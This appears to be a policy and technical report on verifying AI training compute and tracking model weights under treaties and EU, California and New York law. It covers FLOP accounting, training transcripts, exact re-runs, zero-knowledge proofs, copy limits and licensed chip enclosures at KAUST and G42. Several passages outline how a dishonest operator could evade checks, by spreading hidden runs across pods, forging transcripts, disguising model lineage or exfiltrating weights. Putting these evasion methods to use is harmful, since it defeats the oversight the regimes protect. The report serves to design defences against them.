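The forward pass takes about two FLOP per weight per token and the backward pass about four, for a total of about six useful FLOP. If the code repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform about eight, so a run with 10²⁵ useful FLOP takes about 1.3 × 10²⁵ hardware FLOP. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the useful operations, while hardware FLOP utilisation also counts the repeated ones. In this example, chips with 40% hardware FLOP utilisation have 30% model FLOP utilisation.

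If an honest operator declares useful FLOP and the verifier estimates hardware FLOP, a quarter of the computing will appear to be unaccounted for. A dishonest operator could hide other computing by claiming to repeat operations that it performs only once. The operator should therefore declare both figures, and the verifier could re-run a short stretch of training to check which operations the code repeats. Lawmakers still have to decide which figure counts towards a limit on one model's training.

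### What a 5% error can hide

At 40% utilisation, the 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A 5% error in that total is about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so an error of this size could hide the entire training run of such a model.

The same percentage error amounts to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at a site with 10,000 chips and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at one with a million, so a hidden run of a given size is harder to detect at a larger site. Suppose inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP and accept a false alarm in one balance out of twenty. If the errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation can be at most about 1% of the total at the 100,000-chip site and 0.1% at the million-chip site. Even 1% seems ambitious, since Baker and colleagues still list predicting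 a job's utilisation as an open problem.

A verifier could compare declared work with computing done separately for each pod. A pod of 256 H100s performs about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, so a 5% error is 4 × 10²² FLOP. To hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within these errors, a cheater would have to spread it across about 250 pods and combine their results. Network taps between the pods could detect the resulting traffic, although low-communication training would reduce it. Secret experiments that fit within one pod's error would remain hidden. Adding up the pods gives a precise total only if their errors are independent. If inspectors use the same wrong estimate of utilisation everywhere, the site's total is still 5% off.

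The balance alone is therefore too imprecise for the largest sites. But it can still force a cheater to account for most of the chip-hours, which gives the verifier records to test.

### Training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed checking large training runs by repeating small parts of them. (Chinchilla is a language model that took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train.) The proposal adapts "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model, to rules between parties that distrust each other. It works like this:

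1. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run. This contains the settings, the random seed, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. The verifier receives only cryptographic commitments to the transcript.
2. At random moments, each chip's firmware pauses the work and fingerprints the part of the model in its memory.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read the fingerprints. The developer has to supply a transcript that explains each one.
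4. In a small cluster that both sides trust, the verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training with the recorded data, and compares the result with the following checkpoint.

A snapshot of the weights works as evidence because it depends on the entire run up to that point. Even part of a model contains millions of numbers, and another run would practically never produce the same numbers by chance. The verifier repeats only a few stretches of the run because repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original training.

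Shavit accepted an approximate match in the last step because hardware noise makes two runs of the same training diverge. This tolerance leaves some room for forgery. Researchers had already found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning test, and a state might be willing to spend more on forging a transcript than it spent on the training. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem, and two years later Baker and colleagues still listed tests for forged code and data as future work.

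Forgery would be harder if developers had to commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they don't yet know what weights will result or when a chip will take a snapshot. Committing to the data in advance doesn't easily work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its training data during the run by attempting tasks. Rules could also require every run to start from random weights generated by a known method, so that developers couldn't pass off one long run as several short ones. Verifiers could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

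The records and re-runs also cost money. One checkpoint may be terabytes in size, and the developer has to store it until the inspection. Shavit argues that developers would accept a 1% surcharge on training much more readily than a 20% one. Shavit recommends looking for cheaper tests than repeating parts of the training, and reserving more expensive methods for cases that need them.

### How many checks are enough?

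Sampling keeps these costs down. The formula for the chance of drawing a false record also gives the number of random checks, *n*, that a verifier needs:

*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − false fraction)

For 95% confidence of catching an operator that falsifies 1% of its records, *n* is 299. If the operator falsifies 0.1%, it is 2,995.

These numbers hold only if the operator cannot predict the samples and each check always detects a false record. If checks detect only half of the false records sampled, the verifier needs 598 checks instead of 299. If the operator can forge records that pass every test, more checks will not help.

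The verifier also has to decide whether to sample jobs or chip time. A secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be about 3% of the computing at the 100,000-chip site, but the operator might disguise it as one job among a million, and a random sample of jobs would almost certainly miss it. If the verifier picks random moments on random chips, weighted by the computing done, and checks what each chip was doing, 92 checks give a 95% chance of sampling the secret run at least once.

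Shavit's inspections use this kind of sampling. A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP spread over a year needs at least 314 H100s at full speed. If an operator owns 100,000 chips and each takes a snapshot about every ten days, inspectors have to examine 771 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit also estimated that a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need about 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would require 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

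The world's stock has since grown to about 20 million frontier chips, according to Epoch AI. If all of them were as fast as Shavit assumed, the number of inspectors needed would roughly double, which is still manageable. Inspectors also need firmware they can trust to take the snapshots, which is harder to achieve because many existing chips lack the necessary security features.

### Re-running inference exactly

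The drift that made Shavit accept approximate matches comes mostly from rounding. A chip rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Many engineers treat this variation as random noise, and a cheat could hide data or extra work in it.

Cankaya tested inference with standard software on rented Nvidia chips and found that almost none of the variation between runs was random. Two runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, if they used the same type of chip, exact weights, software versions, way of dividing the model among chips, and batch size (the number of requests the chips handled together). The exceptions were some models with compressed weights, for which the software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Of these five conditions, only the batch size changes constantly, so the operator has to record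 one extra number per step.

Rounding differences can therefore be evidence of hidden requests. If an operator adds a secret request to a batch, the batch size changes, which may change the last digits of the declared answers. But some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some developers also use software designed to give the same answer at any batch size, which makes re-runs simpler but removes this clue to hidden requests.

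The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers in part of a small language model. Checking 3,200 requests a day to a model with 100 billion active weights would take at least 30 server processors, compared with about three if they didn't have to imitate the rounding.

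The tests are Cankaya's own, and they cover only inference on Nvidia chips. The full imitation used a model with four billion weights. Training is harder to reproduce because the backward pass more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, though developers can choose software that avoids this.

Another approach is to make the software give the same result under more conditions. Estimates of how much this slows a chip vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a method from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, initially reduced the work a chip could do by about 61.5%, and that another team cut the loss to about 34%. Cankaya gives roughly 20% for the same company's method. The Chinese developer DeepSeek claims that its own version causes very little slowdown. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents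 software that gives identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for a model's large matrix multiplications.

*DiFR* (2025) argues that verifiers will still need statistical tests that allow small differences, because real services use a mix of chips and software. That seems right for a customer comparing cloud providers. But a treaty could require operators to record their exact set-up, and Cankaya's results suggest that a verifier could then demand an exact match for inference.

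### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Re-running the work requires a place where the verifier's computers can safely handle the developer's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof could remove that need. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines a proof that lets a developer show it correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset without revealing anything else about either.

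Their system takes about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Training a large language model takes many thousands of steps, each requiring far more computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds per step for a system that proves only the training of a small add-on to an existing model. This is practical for modest adjustments, but not for building a new model.

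Peigné and colleagues think a different design could handle the largest runs. The developer commits to its data, initial weights and training procedure before training starts. During training, the chips fingerprint intermediate results at every step, and taps fingerprint the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks a step, and the developer re-runs it on its own chips. The developer then proves that randomly chosen numbers match the fingerprints and follow from the declared arithmetic. If 1% of the numbers were falsified, checking 4,605 of them would have about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing it. The proof can also include a running total of FLOP, so that it fails if the run exceeds a limit the developer declared in advance.

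The team estimates that this would add 2 to 10% overhead to training a model like Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. Earlier work had put the overhead at about 500,000 times the training itself. Most of the reduction comes from proving a sample of the arithmetic instead of all of it. The largest remaining source of overhead is making training exactly reproducible, which slowed training of a model with seven billion weights by 1.6 to 8.2% on eight H100s.

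Peigné and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 open problems. They consider proving the backward pass the riskiest, and say that failing to solve it would mean redesigning the system. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token. Much current frontier development uses at least one of these.

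Liang and colleagues avoid the backward pass. The developer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so that the developer can't prepare the model for them. The developer then proves the model's score. The proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations the prototype covers. It could show that a model meets a safety standard, but it can't verify the computing declared for training because it contains no information about how much was used.

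| Method | Reported cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating parts of training (Shavit) | Depends on the share repeated | A design, without an experiment |
| Exact re-runs of inference (Cankaya) | One extra number per step for the operator; tens to hundreds of processors for the verifier | Cankaya's own tests |
| Proof of full training (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | About 15 minutes per step | The team's test on a small image network |
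| Proof of training an add-on (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | About 17 seconds per step | The developers' own test |
| Proof of sampled training steps (Peigné and colleagues) | 2–10% of the training cost | An estimate; the team measured only parts of it |
| Proof of a model's score (Liang and colleagues) | 41–131 seconds | The team's test of the main operations |

None of these tests involved an operator trying to cheat. Even a perfect proof of a declared run would not show how the 11 million unexplained chip-hours in the example were used, so proofs and re-runs do not replace the balance.

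### Work that has nothing to do with AI

AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing something else. Until there is one, the proposal would exempt some chips from monitoring, and the verifier's conclusions would cover only the rest. If an operator of 100,000 H100s exempted 10% of them, those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, three times the EU threshold.

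A verifier could re-run a sample of scientific jobs, as it would AI jobs, if the jobs are reproducible and their owner is willing to submit them. A weapons laboratory probably wouldn't be willing to. Its chips could go into a separate enclosure with connections too slow for them to join a larger training run, and the parties could limit the number of these chips. Shavit suggests a similar restriction on links for chips that schools and small research groups use, but leaves open how inspectors would confirm the wiring.

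### When the numbers disagree

Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms at this scale. A verifier that checks 3,200 records a day makes nearly 1.2 million checks a year. If one honest record in 10,000 fails, a single site produces about 117 false alarms a year. If one in a million fails, it produces about one. The balance also produces false alarms. With 100 sites, quarterly accounts and a 5% false-alarm rate, inspectors would have to investigate about 20 honest sites a year.

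Exact re-runs leave fewer ambiguous cases, because a result either matches or it doesn't. But a mismatch can still have an innocent cause, and in a working paper Cankaya allows for wrongly recorded settings and technical faults. Chips occasionally produce wrong results without any error message, and Peigné and colleagues list distinguishing such faults from cheating as an open problem.

If a re-run doesn't match the record, an inspector could start with the explanation that is easiest to check. A second re-run on another machine would show whether the checking equipment was at fault. Trying neighbouring batch sizes or software versions might reveal a clerical error. If the mismatch remains, the inspector could draw several hundred more records from the same chips and week. Random faults should be rare and scattered, whereas a hidden training run would probably leave false records on many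 chips over a long period.

For training, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a way to find where two versions of a run diverge. The auditor repeats the training and stores fingerprints of the weights. The trainer and auditor compare their fingerprints at the midpoint, then do the same within whichever half contains the first difference, until they reach a single step. In a run of a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons. Repeating an entire frontier run would be impractical for a verifier, but it could repeat a suspicious stretch between two checkpoints and search that in the same way.

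A gap in the balance is harder to resolve because there may be no record to re-run. Inspectors can compare power readings hall by hall, look for a badly calibrated meter and check whether the operator repeated more operations than it declared. The operator may say it lost the logs. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do, but logs can be lost by accident. The parties could agree in advance to count hours without records as unexplained and to limit how many a site may accumulate before inspectors can demand access to its chips.

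## Can models and copies of weights be counted?

Re-running declared work can show that a particular file of weights produced a particular answer, but not how many copies of the file exist or whether a slightly different file counts as the same model. A register of models therefore has to specify whether it lists legal products, each with all its updates; exact files of weights; or physical copies of those files, on particular disks or in the memory of particular chips. Publishers make a similar distinction between a novel, the exact text of one edition and a printed copy.

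### Why copies don't balance

A model with one trillion weights (also called parameters), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That is 8 × 10¹² bits, so a 100 Gbit/s link copies it in about 80 seconds. Training it on 20 trillion tokens, at six FLOP per weight per token, would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about five weeks on 100,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed.

Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the nuclear balance equation can't reveal an extra copy. Deletion is just as hard to record, because an operator can show that it wiped one machine but not that it has no other copy.

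Honest operators also make copies constantly. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for a one-terabyte model, so a site with 100,000 of them could hold up to 6,250 working copies, plus those on its disks. The number changes whenever the operator restarts servers or switches chips to another model. Inspectors could count the copies on a given day, but the total would be of little use to them because a single copy outside the site matters more than a thousand additional copies inside it.

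Inspectors can therefore register products and files, but they have to control copies indirectly, by limiting where weights may be kept and how fast they can be transferred out.

### Where the law draws the line around a model

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the start of a model's life at the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities. Anything the same developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same model. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers compress, merge and distil models so often that it is hard to say where one ends. (Distilling means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher".)

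Under the EU's rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions, such as a model that can only transcribe speech. The definition also leaves out models that a developer uses only for research before release, so an inspector looking for a secret model could not rely on the EU's records.

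Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. As an indicative test, the Commission treats a change as significant if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. For the trillion-weight model, the threshold would be 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

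If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model, and that model has systemic risk, the threshold drops to a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. So a company that spends 10²⁵ FLOP on modifying the trillion-weight model becomes a provider if it can't determine or estimate the original model's compute, but not if it can. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Neither document is binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

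Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must make sure that a model complies after a modification below the one-third threshold. The law firm infers that the original provider remains responsible, even though someone else made the change. A register might then have no up-to-date entry for a model whose biases and risks have changed. Companies also seem able to avoid the threshold by splitting a modification between them. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original compute, they nearly double the total, but on a literal reading none of them becomes a provider.

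California's SB 53 has no one-third rule. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes. A developer has to publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version", but large developers define for themselves when a change is substantial, so two of them could treat the same kind of update differently.

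It is less clear whether an outsider who modifies a frontier model counts as a frontier developer. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The natural reading is that a company adding a little fine-tuning doesn't qualify, because it never used 10²⁶ operations itself. This isn't certain, however, because the count also includes the original training run. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the laws apply to them.

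New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses almost the same definition. The original version, signed in December 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Cooley reports that the March 2026 amendments removed this provision and a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The new definition is simpler to apply, but a capable distilled model can now fall outside it.

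SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed compute threshold for modifications. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model, and fine-tuning it with less would have created a "derivative". A fixed threshold is easier for a modifier to apply than the EU's relative one, because the modifier doesn't need to know the original model's training compute.

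California may still make its definitions easier to audit. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, and one factor it must consider is whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

### What counts as training compute?

All these thresholds depend on which compute the developer has to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for counting nearly everything a developer spends on a project, because developers can hide compute in any exempt activity. The European Commission also starts from the broad principle that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities should count, but it allows more exceptions.

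| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating training data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts |
| Generating training data that is public | Doesn't count | Counts, unless someone else made the data freely available |
| Training the teacher model for distillation | Doesn't count | Counts, unless the teacher is someone else's open model |
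| Failed experiments and discarded runs | Don't count if they only taught the developers something | Count |
| Repeating operations to save memory | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Merging in or starting from existing weights | The compute behind those weights counts | Doesn't count if the weights are someone else's open release |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if it only reduces risk |

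Casper and colleagues illustrate the problem with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of training R1, the teacher model that improved V3's abilities. This is a strong example against narrow accounting, but DeepSeek built the published version of R1 on V3's own base model, so a rule that counts the training of a model's ancestors must also avoid counting the same run twice.

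The exemption for open resources could create another loophole. A developer might publish a partly trained model, then download it and continue training without counting the earlier compute. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months. They would treat companies that formally collaborate as one developer, so partners couldn't stay below a threshold by passing a model back and forth. They also want itemised reports that auditors can check, and a separate cost threshold in case a developer understates its compute.

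The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, prefers a narrower count that leaves out repeated operations and discarded branches of development. This would help inspectors, who can check a single run more easily than years of experiments. But companies also benefit from a count that keeps their models below the thresholds.

None of these totals will match a site's computing records. A model's cumulative compute can include work that another company did on other chips years earlier, while a site's records also include failed experiments that the law may ignore. An inspector would need an itemised list to reconcile the two. Even then, the legal figure is approximate, because the European Commission accepts an error of 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

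### One family of models under three laws

Suppose that company A trains the trillion-weight model and releases it. The model then acquires four descendants, all invented:

- Company B fine-tunes it on 100 billion tokens of medical text. This takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.5% of the original compute.
- Company C compresses it by rounding each weight from eight bits to four. The file shrinks to 500 gigabytes, and the work takes hardly any computing.
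- Company A distils it into a student with 100 billion weights, trained from scratch on 10 trillion tokens.
- Company D averages the weights of B's medical version with those of a legal version that another company fine-tuned from the same base.

The student's compute total can vary more than twentyfold depending on what is counted. Its own training takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The teacher also generates 2.5 trillion tokens of private training data, at two FLOP per weight per token, which adds 5 × 10²⁴. Company A keeps only a fifth of those tokens, but the Commission counts them all, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Counting only the tokens A kept would give 7 × 10²⁴. If A published the tokens, none would count and the total would be 6 × 10²⁴. Under the principles of Casper and colleagues, the teacher's training counts as well, which brings the total to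 about 1.3 × 10²⁶.

The merged model is harder to classify. Averaging a trillion pairs of weights takes less than a second of an H100's arithmetic, but the Commission also counts the compute used to produce the weights being merged. D exceeds the one-third threshold and becomes a provider if the legal version's compute includes all of the base model's, but is far below it if only the legal fine-tuning counts. The guidelines don't specify which applies when both versions come from the same base model. Counting only the fine-tuning seems more sensible, because D's version was already built on the base model and gains nothing new from it in the merge.

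| Version | EU | California and New York | New file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (A) | New model, presumed to carry systemic risk | Frontier model | Yes |
| Fine-tuned version (B) | No new provider | Probably no new frontier developer | Yes |
| Compressed version (C) | No new provider | Probably no new frontier developer | Yes |
| Distilled student (A) | Probably a new model, presumed to carry systemic risk | Not a frontier model | Yes |
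| Merged model (D) | Depends on how the base model's compute counts | Probably no new frontier developer | Yes |

The same family thus counts as five files, two or three models under EU rules, and one frontier model under American rules. The count also depends on who does the fine-tuning. If A had done the medical fine-tuning itself, the EU would treat the result as the same model, while California might require a new report if A considered the change substantial.

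Casper and colleagues mention that regulators may prefer to regulate developers or whole families of models, since near-identical versions usually behave alike and checking each one would be redundant. They leave the details open. An inspector could register families for legal purposes and list the files under each, noting which files each one was derived from.

### Fingerprints for files and tests for relatives

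A cryptographic hash is the simplest kind of fingerprint for a file, and anyone who hashes the same file gets the same result. A commitment often adds a secret random number so outsiders can't confirm a guess about the contents. If a stolen weights file turns up, a plain hash lets the verifier match it to the register without having seen the original.

A matching hash is close to conclusive evidence that two weight files are identical, but a mismatch is weak evidence that the models differ, because even a tiny change to the weights or a different file format produces a new hash. A prover can therefore disguise a registered model in minutes, while an honest developer who updates a model weekly needs 52 new entries a year. Hashes work best where the prover has to show that it used a particular file. Cankaya's exact re-runs of inference could link an answer to that file, because an answer that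 matches to the last bit almost certainly came from the registered weights.

Lineage tests measure resemblance instead. One simple measure is the cosine similarity of two sets of weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. For two independent sets of *n* random numbers centred on zero, the similarity typically differs from 0 by about 1/√*n*. With a trillion weights, that is one millionth, so even a similarity of 0.01 would be far too large to be a coincidence. Real weights aren't perfectly random, but 0.01 is 10,000 times the typical chance value, which leaves plenty of room for error.

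Fine-tuned weights usually still closely resemble the base model's. If fine-tuning shifts the weights by 1% of their overall size in an unrelated direction, their similarity to the base model is still 0.99995. Rounding also preserves most of this resemblance, so such tests should link the base model to B's, C's and D's versions.

A developer trying to hide that two models are related can shuffle the internal units within a layer of one model and rearrange the next layer to match. The model gives the same answers, apart from rounding, but its weights are in a different order, so a simple comparison shows little resemblance. The verifier then has to work out which units correspond before comparing the weights. Further training and changes to the model's structure make the units harder to match.

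The distilled student is a more serious problem. It started from its own random weights, so its final weights needn't resemble the teacher's. The verifier could compare the two models' answers, but models that learned from similar web pages may also give similar answers. Training records are better evidence. If a developer has to commit to its training data in advance, as in Shavit's proposal for training transcripts, the data can show where the teacher's outputs entered the run.

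Comparing weights directly requires access to both models' files, which developers guard closely. The secure facility proposed for re-runs could hold the files during the test and report only whether they appear related. Proving that one model descends from another would not show that the descendant is dangerous, or that it is as safe as its parent.

### Approved models and guarded copies

If inspectors have a list of approved models, they don't need to count copies at a declared site. The operator may run as many copies as it likes, as long as each file's hash is on the list. Inspectors can use network taps and re-runs to check that the chips use only approved weights.

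A large new model is hard to bring in unnoticed, because the trillion-weight model takes up a terabyte, whereas a request of a million tokens takes up a few megabytes. But developers can also change a model's behaviour with a small add-on, which supplies extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. An add-on with a thousandth as many weights would take up about a gigabyte. The list therefore has to cover add-ons as well as full models, and inspectors have to watch for the operator building either one inside the site.

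Approved lists suit a site that serves a few stable models but would burden a cloud company whose customers upload thousands of fine-tuned versions. Inspectors could approve a base model and a permitted range of changes to it, but they would need lineage tests or training records to tell whether a version stayed within that range.

A second option is to restrict weights to registered storage sites. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. This gives inspectors a modest starting point, but the law doesn't require developers to list where the copies are. A stricter rule could create a register of every site allowed to hold a readable copy and require notice before the operator sends one to a new site.

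Decryption keys might be easier to count than copies of the weights. If the developer encrypts the weights, a copied file is useless without the key. The developer could keep the keys in a small number of tamper-resistant devices, each with a serial number, and inspectors could count those devices as they count chips. This protection is weakest when the model is in use, because chips need decrypted weights to answer questions. At that stage, it depends on the chips and the people who run them.

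Limits on outgoing data address theft from a site in use, but they have to apply to the site as a whole. In the earlier example, a 72-chip machine was limited to 10⁷ bytes per second, which would almost stop ordinary training between machines. At that rate, one machine would need about 28 hours to send out a terabyte, but a site with 100,000 chips has nearly 1,400 such machines, and together they could send it out in 72 seconds.

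A limit on total outgoing traffic works much better. Suppose the site's answers to customers amount to 4 gigabytes a day, and inspectors cap outgoing traffic at that level. A thief would need 250 days to send out the base model even if stolen data replaced every answer, and customers would notice long before then. The compressed version would take half as long, and the 100-gigabyte student only 25 days. Checking how predictable the answers are could reduce the leak further. Guards would also have to search people at the door for disks and memory cards.

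In January 2025, the US government issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which, according to Casper and colleagues, restricted exporting copies of a model's weights if its development took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, just before companies had to start complying. The guidance it issued at the same time covered AI chips and their use, and did not set a new limit on exporting weights.

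### When the weights are already out

Once a developer publishes weights, nobody can know how many copies exist. The register can still list the legal model and the file's hash, but not a meaningful inventory of copies. A later order to withdraw the model would remove it from public websites but leave private copies in place.

The EU exempts developers of free, open-source models from part of the paperwork, unless the model carries systemic risk. For modified versions, the compute total depends on the accounting rule. Suppose that company A publishes its base model and a start-up spends 10²⁴ FLOP improving it. Casper and colleagues would generally count only the start-up's 10²⁴, because the origins of open models are often poorly documented and anyone can use them. The Commission's method would also include the base model's 1.2 × 10²⁶. The smaller figure should be compared with the start-up's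 chips, but the larger one is a better guide to what the model can do.

Theft is harder to detect, because the original file is still in its registered place with the right hash and the next inspection finds nothing wrong. The owner may not report the loss. Under SB 53, according to AGORA, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury (the harm it leads to may also qualify on other grounds). A verifier that relied on these incident reports could go on treating a model as secure after a rival had obtained it. It would make more sense for an inventory of weights to require owners to report any suspected loss.

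The usual reply is that someone who steals the base model avoids five weeks of training on 100,000 chips but still needs chips to run it. At two FLOP per weight per token, each token takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP, so an H100 at 40% of its peak speed can generate at most 200 tokens a second. If a million users each need 10,000 tokens a day, the service needs at least 580 H100s. An operation of that size should appear in a chip register, or at least leave some registered chips unaccounted for.

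This reply is convincing for a service with a million users, or for a state that wants to use a stolen model throughout its economy. It is weaker for a small group with a narrow purpose. Sixteen H100s could hold the base model and generate up to 276 million tokens a day. The actual output would be lower because the weights leave little memory for handling many requests at once, but even a tenth of that maximum would be roughly 20 million words a day, enough for fraud or a propaganda campaign. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token would produce more text on the same chips.

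Counting chips helps least with the smaller models derived from the original. The compressed version fits in the memory of seven H100s, and the student model, at one byte per weight, fits in two. Both are well below the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

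## Which units do laws and export licences already use?

Governments already impose rules on some of these units. The United States uses export licences to keep advanced chips away from China and several other countries, some American states regulate AI developers, and the EU regulates models. The closest arrangement to an inspected enclosure is at a Saudi university, which runs its American chips under US licence conditions.

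### A licensed part of a supercomputer

Shaheen III, a supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), has two partitions, one with ordinary processors and one with 2,800 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which includes an H100. The university took ownership of the GH200 chips in October 2025, according to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls within the US Commerce Department, set the licence conditions. At 40% of peak speed, the GH200 partition would take 103 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and nearly three years to perform 10²⁶.

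The chips fill seven cabinets, so the physical boundary is easy to describe. KAUST's user guide, *Shaheen III GPU*, also describes a separate way in. Users need an account for the partition and log in through a virtual desktop, which shows them the screen of a machine at the university. Off campus, they must first connect to the university's private network. A virtual desktop lets an operator block file transfers to users' own computers, which helps keep model weights inside. KAUST's flyer for users, *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026), lists 20 petabytes of encrypted storage for the partition.

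KAUST restricts access when users travel to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Users can have 64 chips by default. To get more, they have to justify the request and show that their program would make good use of them. Jobs in the default queue can last 24 hours. In that time, 64 chips at 40% of peak speed perform about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval. But users can save a model's state and continue in the next job, so an inspector would have to add up all the jobs in a project. The system keeps at least some of the necessary records, since users can look up how many hours their project has left.

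Licences can also restrict research subjects. KAUST's *KSL Shaheen HPC Systems Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024), which predates the new partition, allowed scientific work only in listed fields such as solar energy, desalination, Red Sea ecology and genomics. AI was not on the list, so different terms presumably apply to the new chips. Access was open to authorised students and staff, to organisations and nationals of three tiers of countries, and to institutions that the US government had specifically approved.

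The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal checks the arrangement as the partition's "third-party security consultant", a role that requires the Commerce Department's approval. Its *Verifying the Stack* (2026) explains that KAUST already had a committee, set up in 2009, to evaluate research projects. The university extended this system to cover controls on AI models, end-use screening and data handling.

The consultancy discloses an interest in the matter and says its team helped design a similar arrangement for the Emirati company G42 while at another firm. It also recommends making outside consultants a regular part of the system. As evidence that the controls work, it cites the partition's speed, its research output and the fact that it met its deadlines. This shows that scientists can work under the controls, but not that the controls would catch someone misusing the chips. The paper contains no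 results from audits or tests with simulated cheating. Neither the paper nor KAUST's user guides reproduce the licence conditions, so outsiders can't check whether the university meets them.

The partition therefore resembles an enclosure mainly in its boundary. The published controls focus on approving people and projects before work starts, rather than on checking what the chips computed. Alvarez & Marsal concedes that the problem of checking end use is only partly solved, because inspectors must either examine customers' inputs and outputs, which may conflict with confidentiality and data-protection law, or use measurements that reveal the type of work without its content.

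### G42's regulated environment

G42 is the UAE's leading AI company and has state backing. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42, and the same number to the Saudi company Humain. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

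G42 announced that the chips would operate in its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of physical and software controls developed with the American and Emirati governments. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that the company keeps its computing hardware physically separate from security cameras, cooling and other systems, so an attacker who finds a flaw in a camera should be unable to reach the servers. The hardware comes only from Western countries, to avoid hidden Chinese access. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* adds that the controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, an American government catalogue of security measures.

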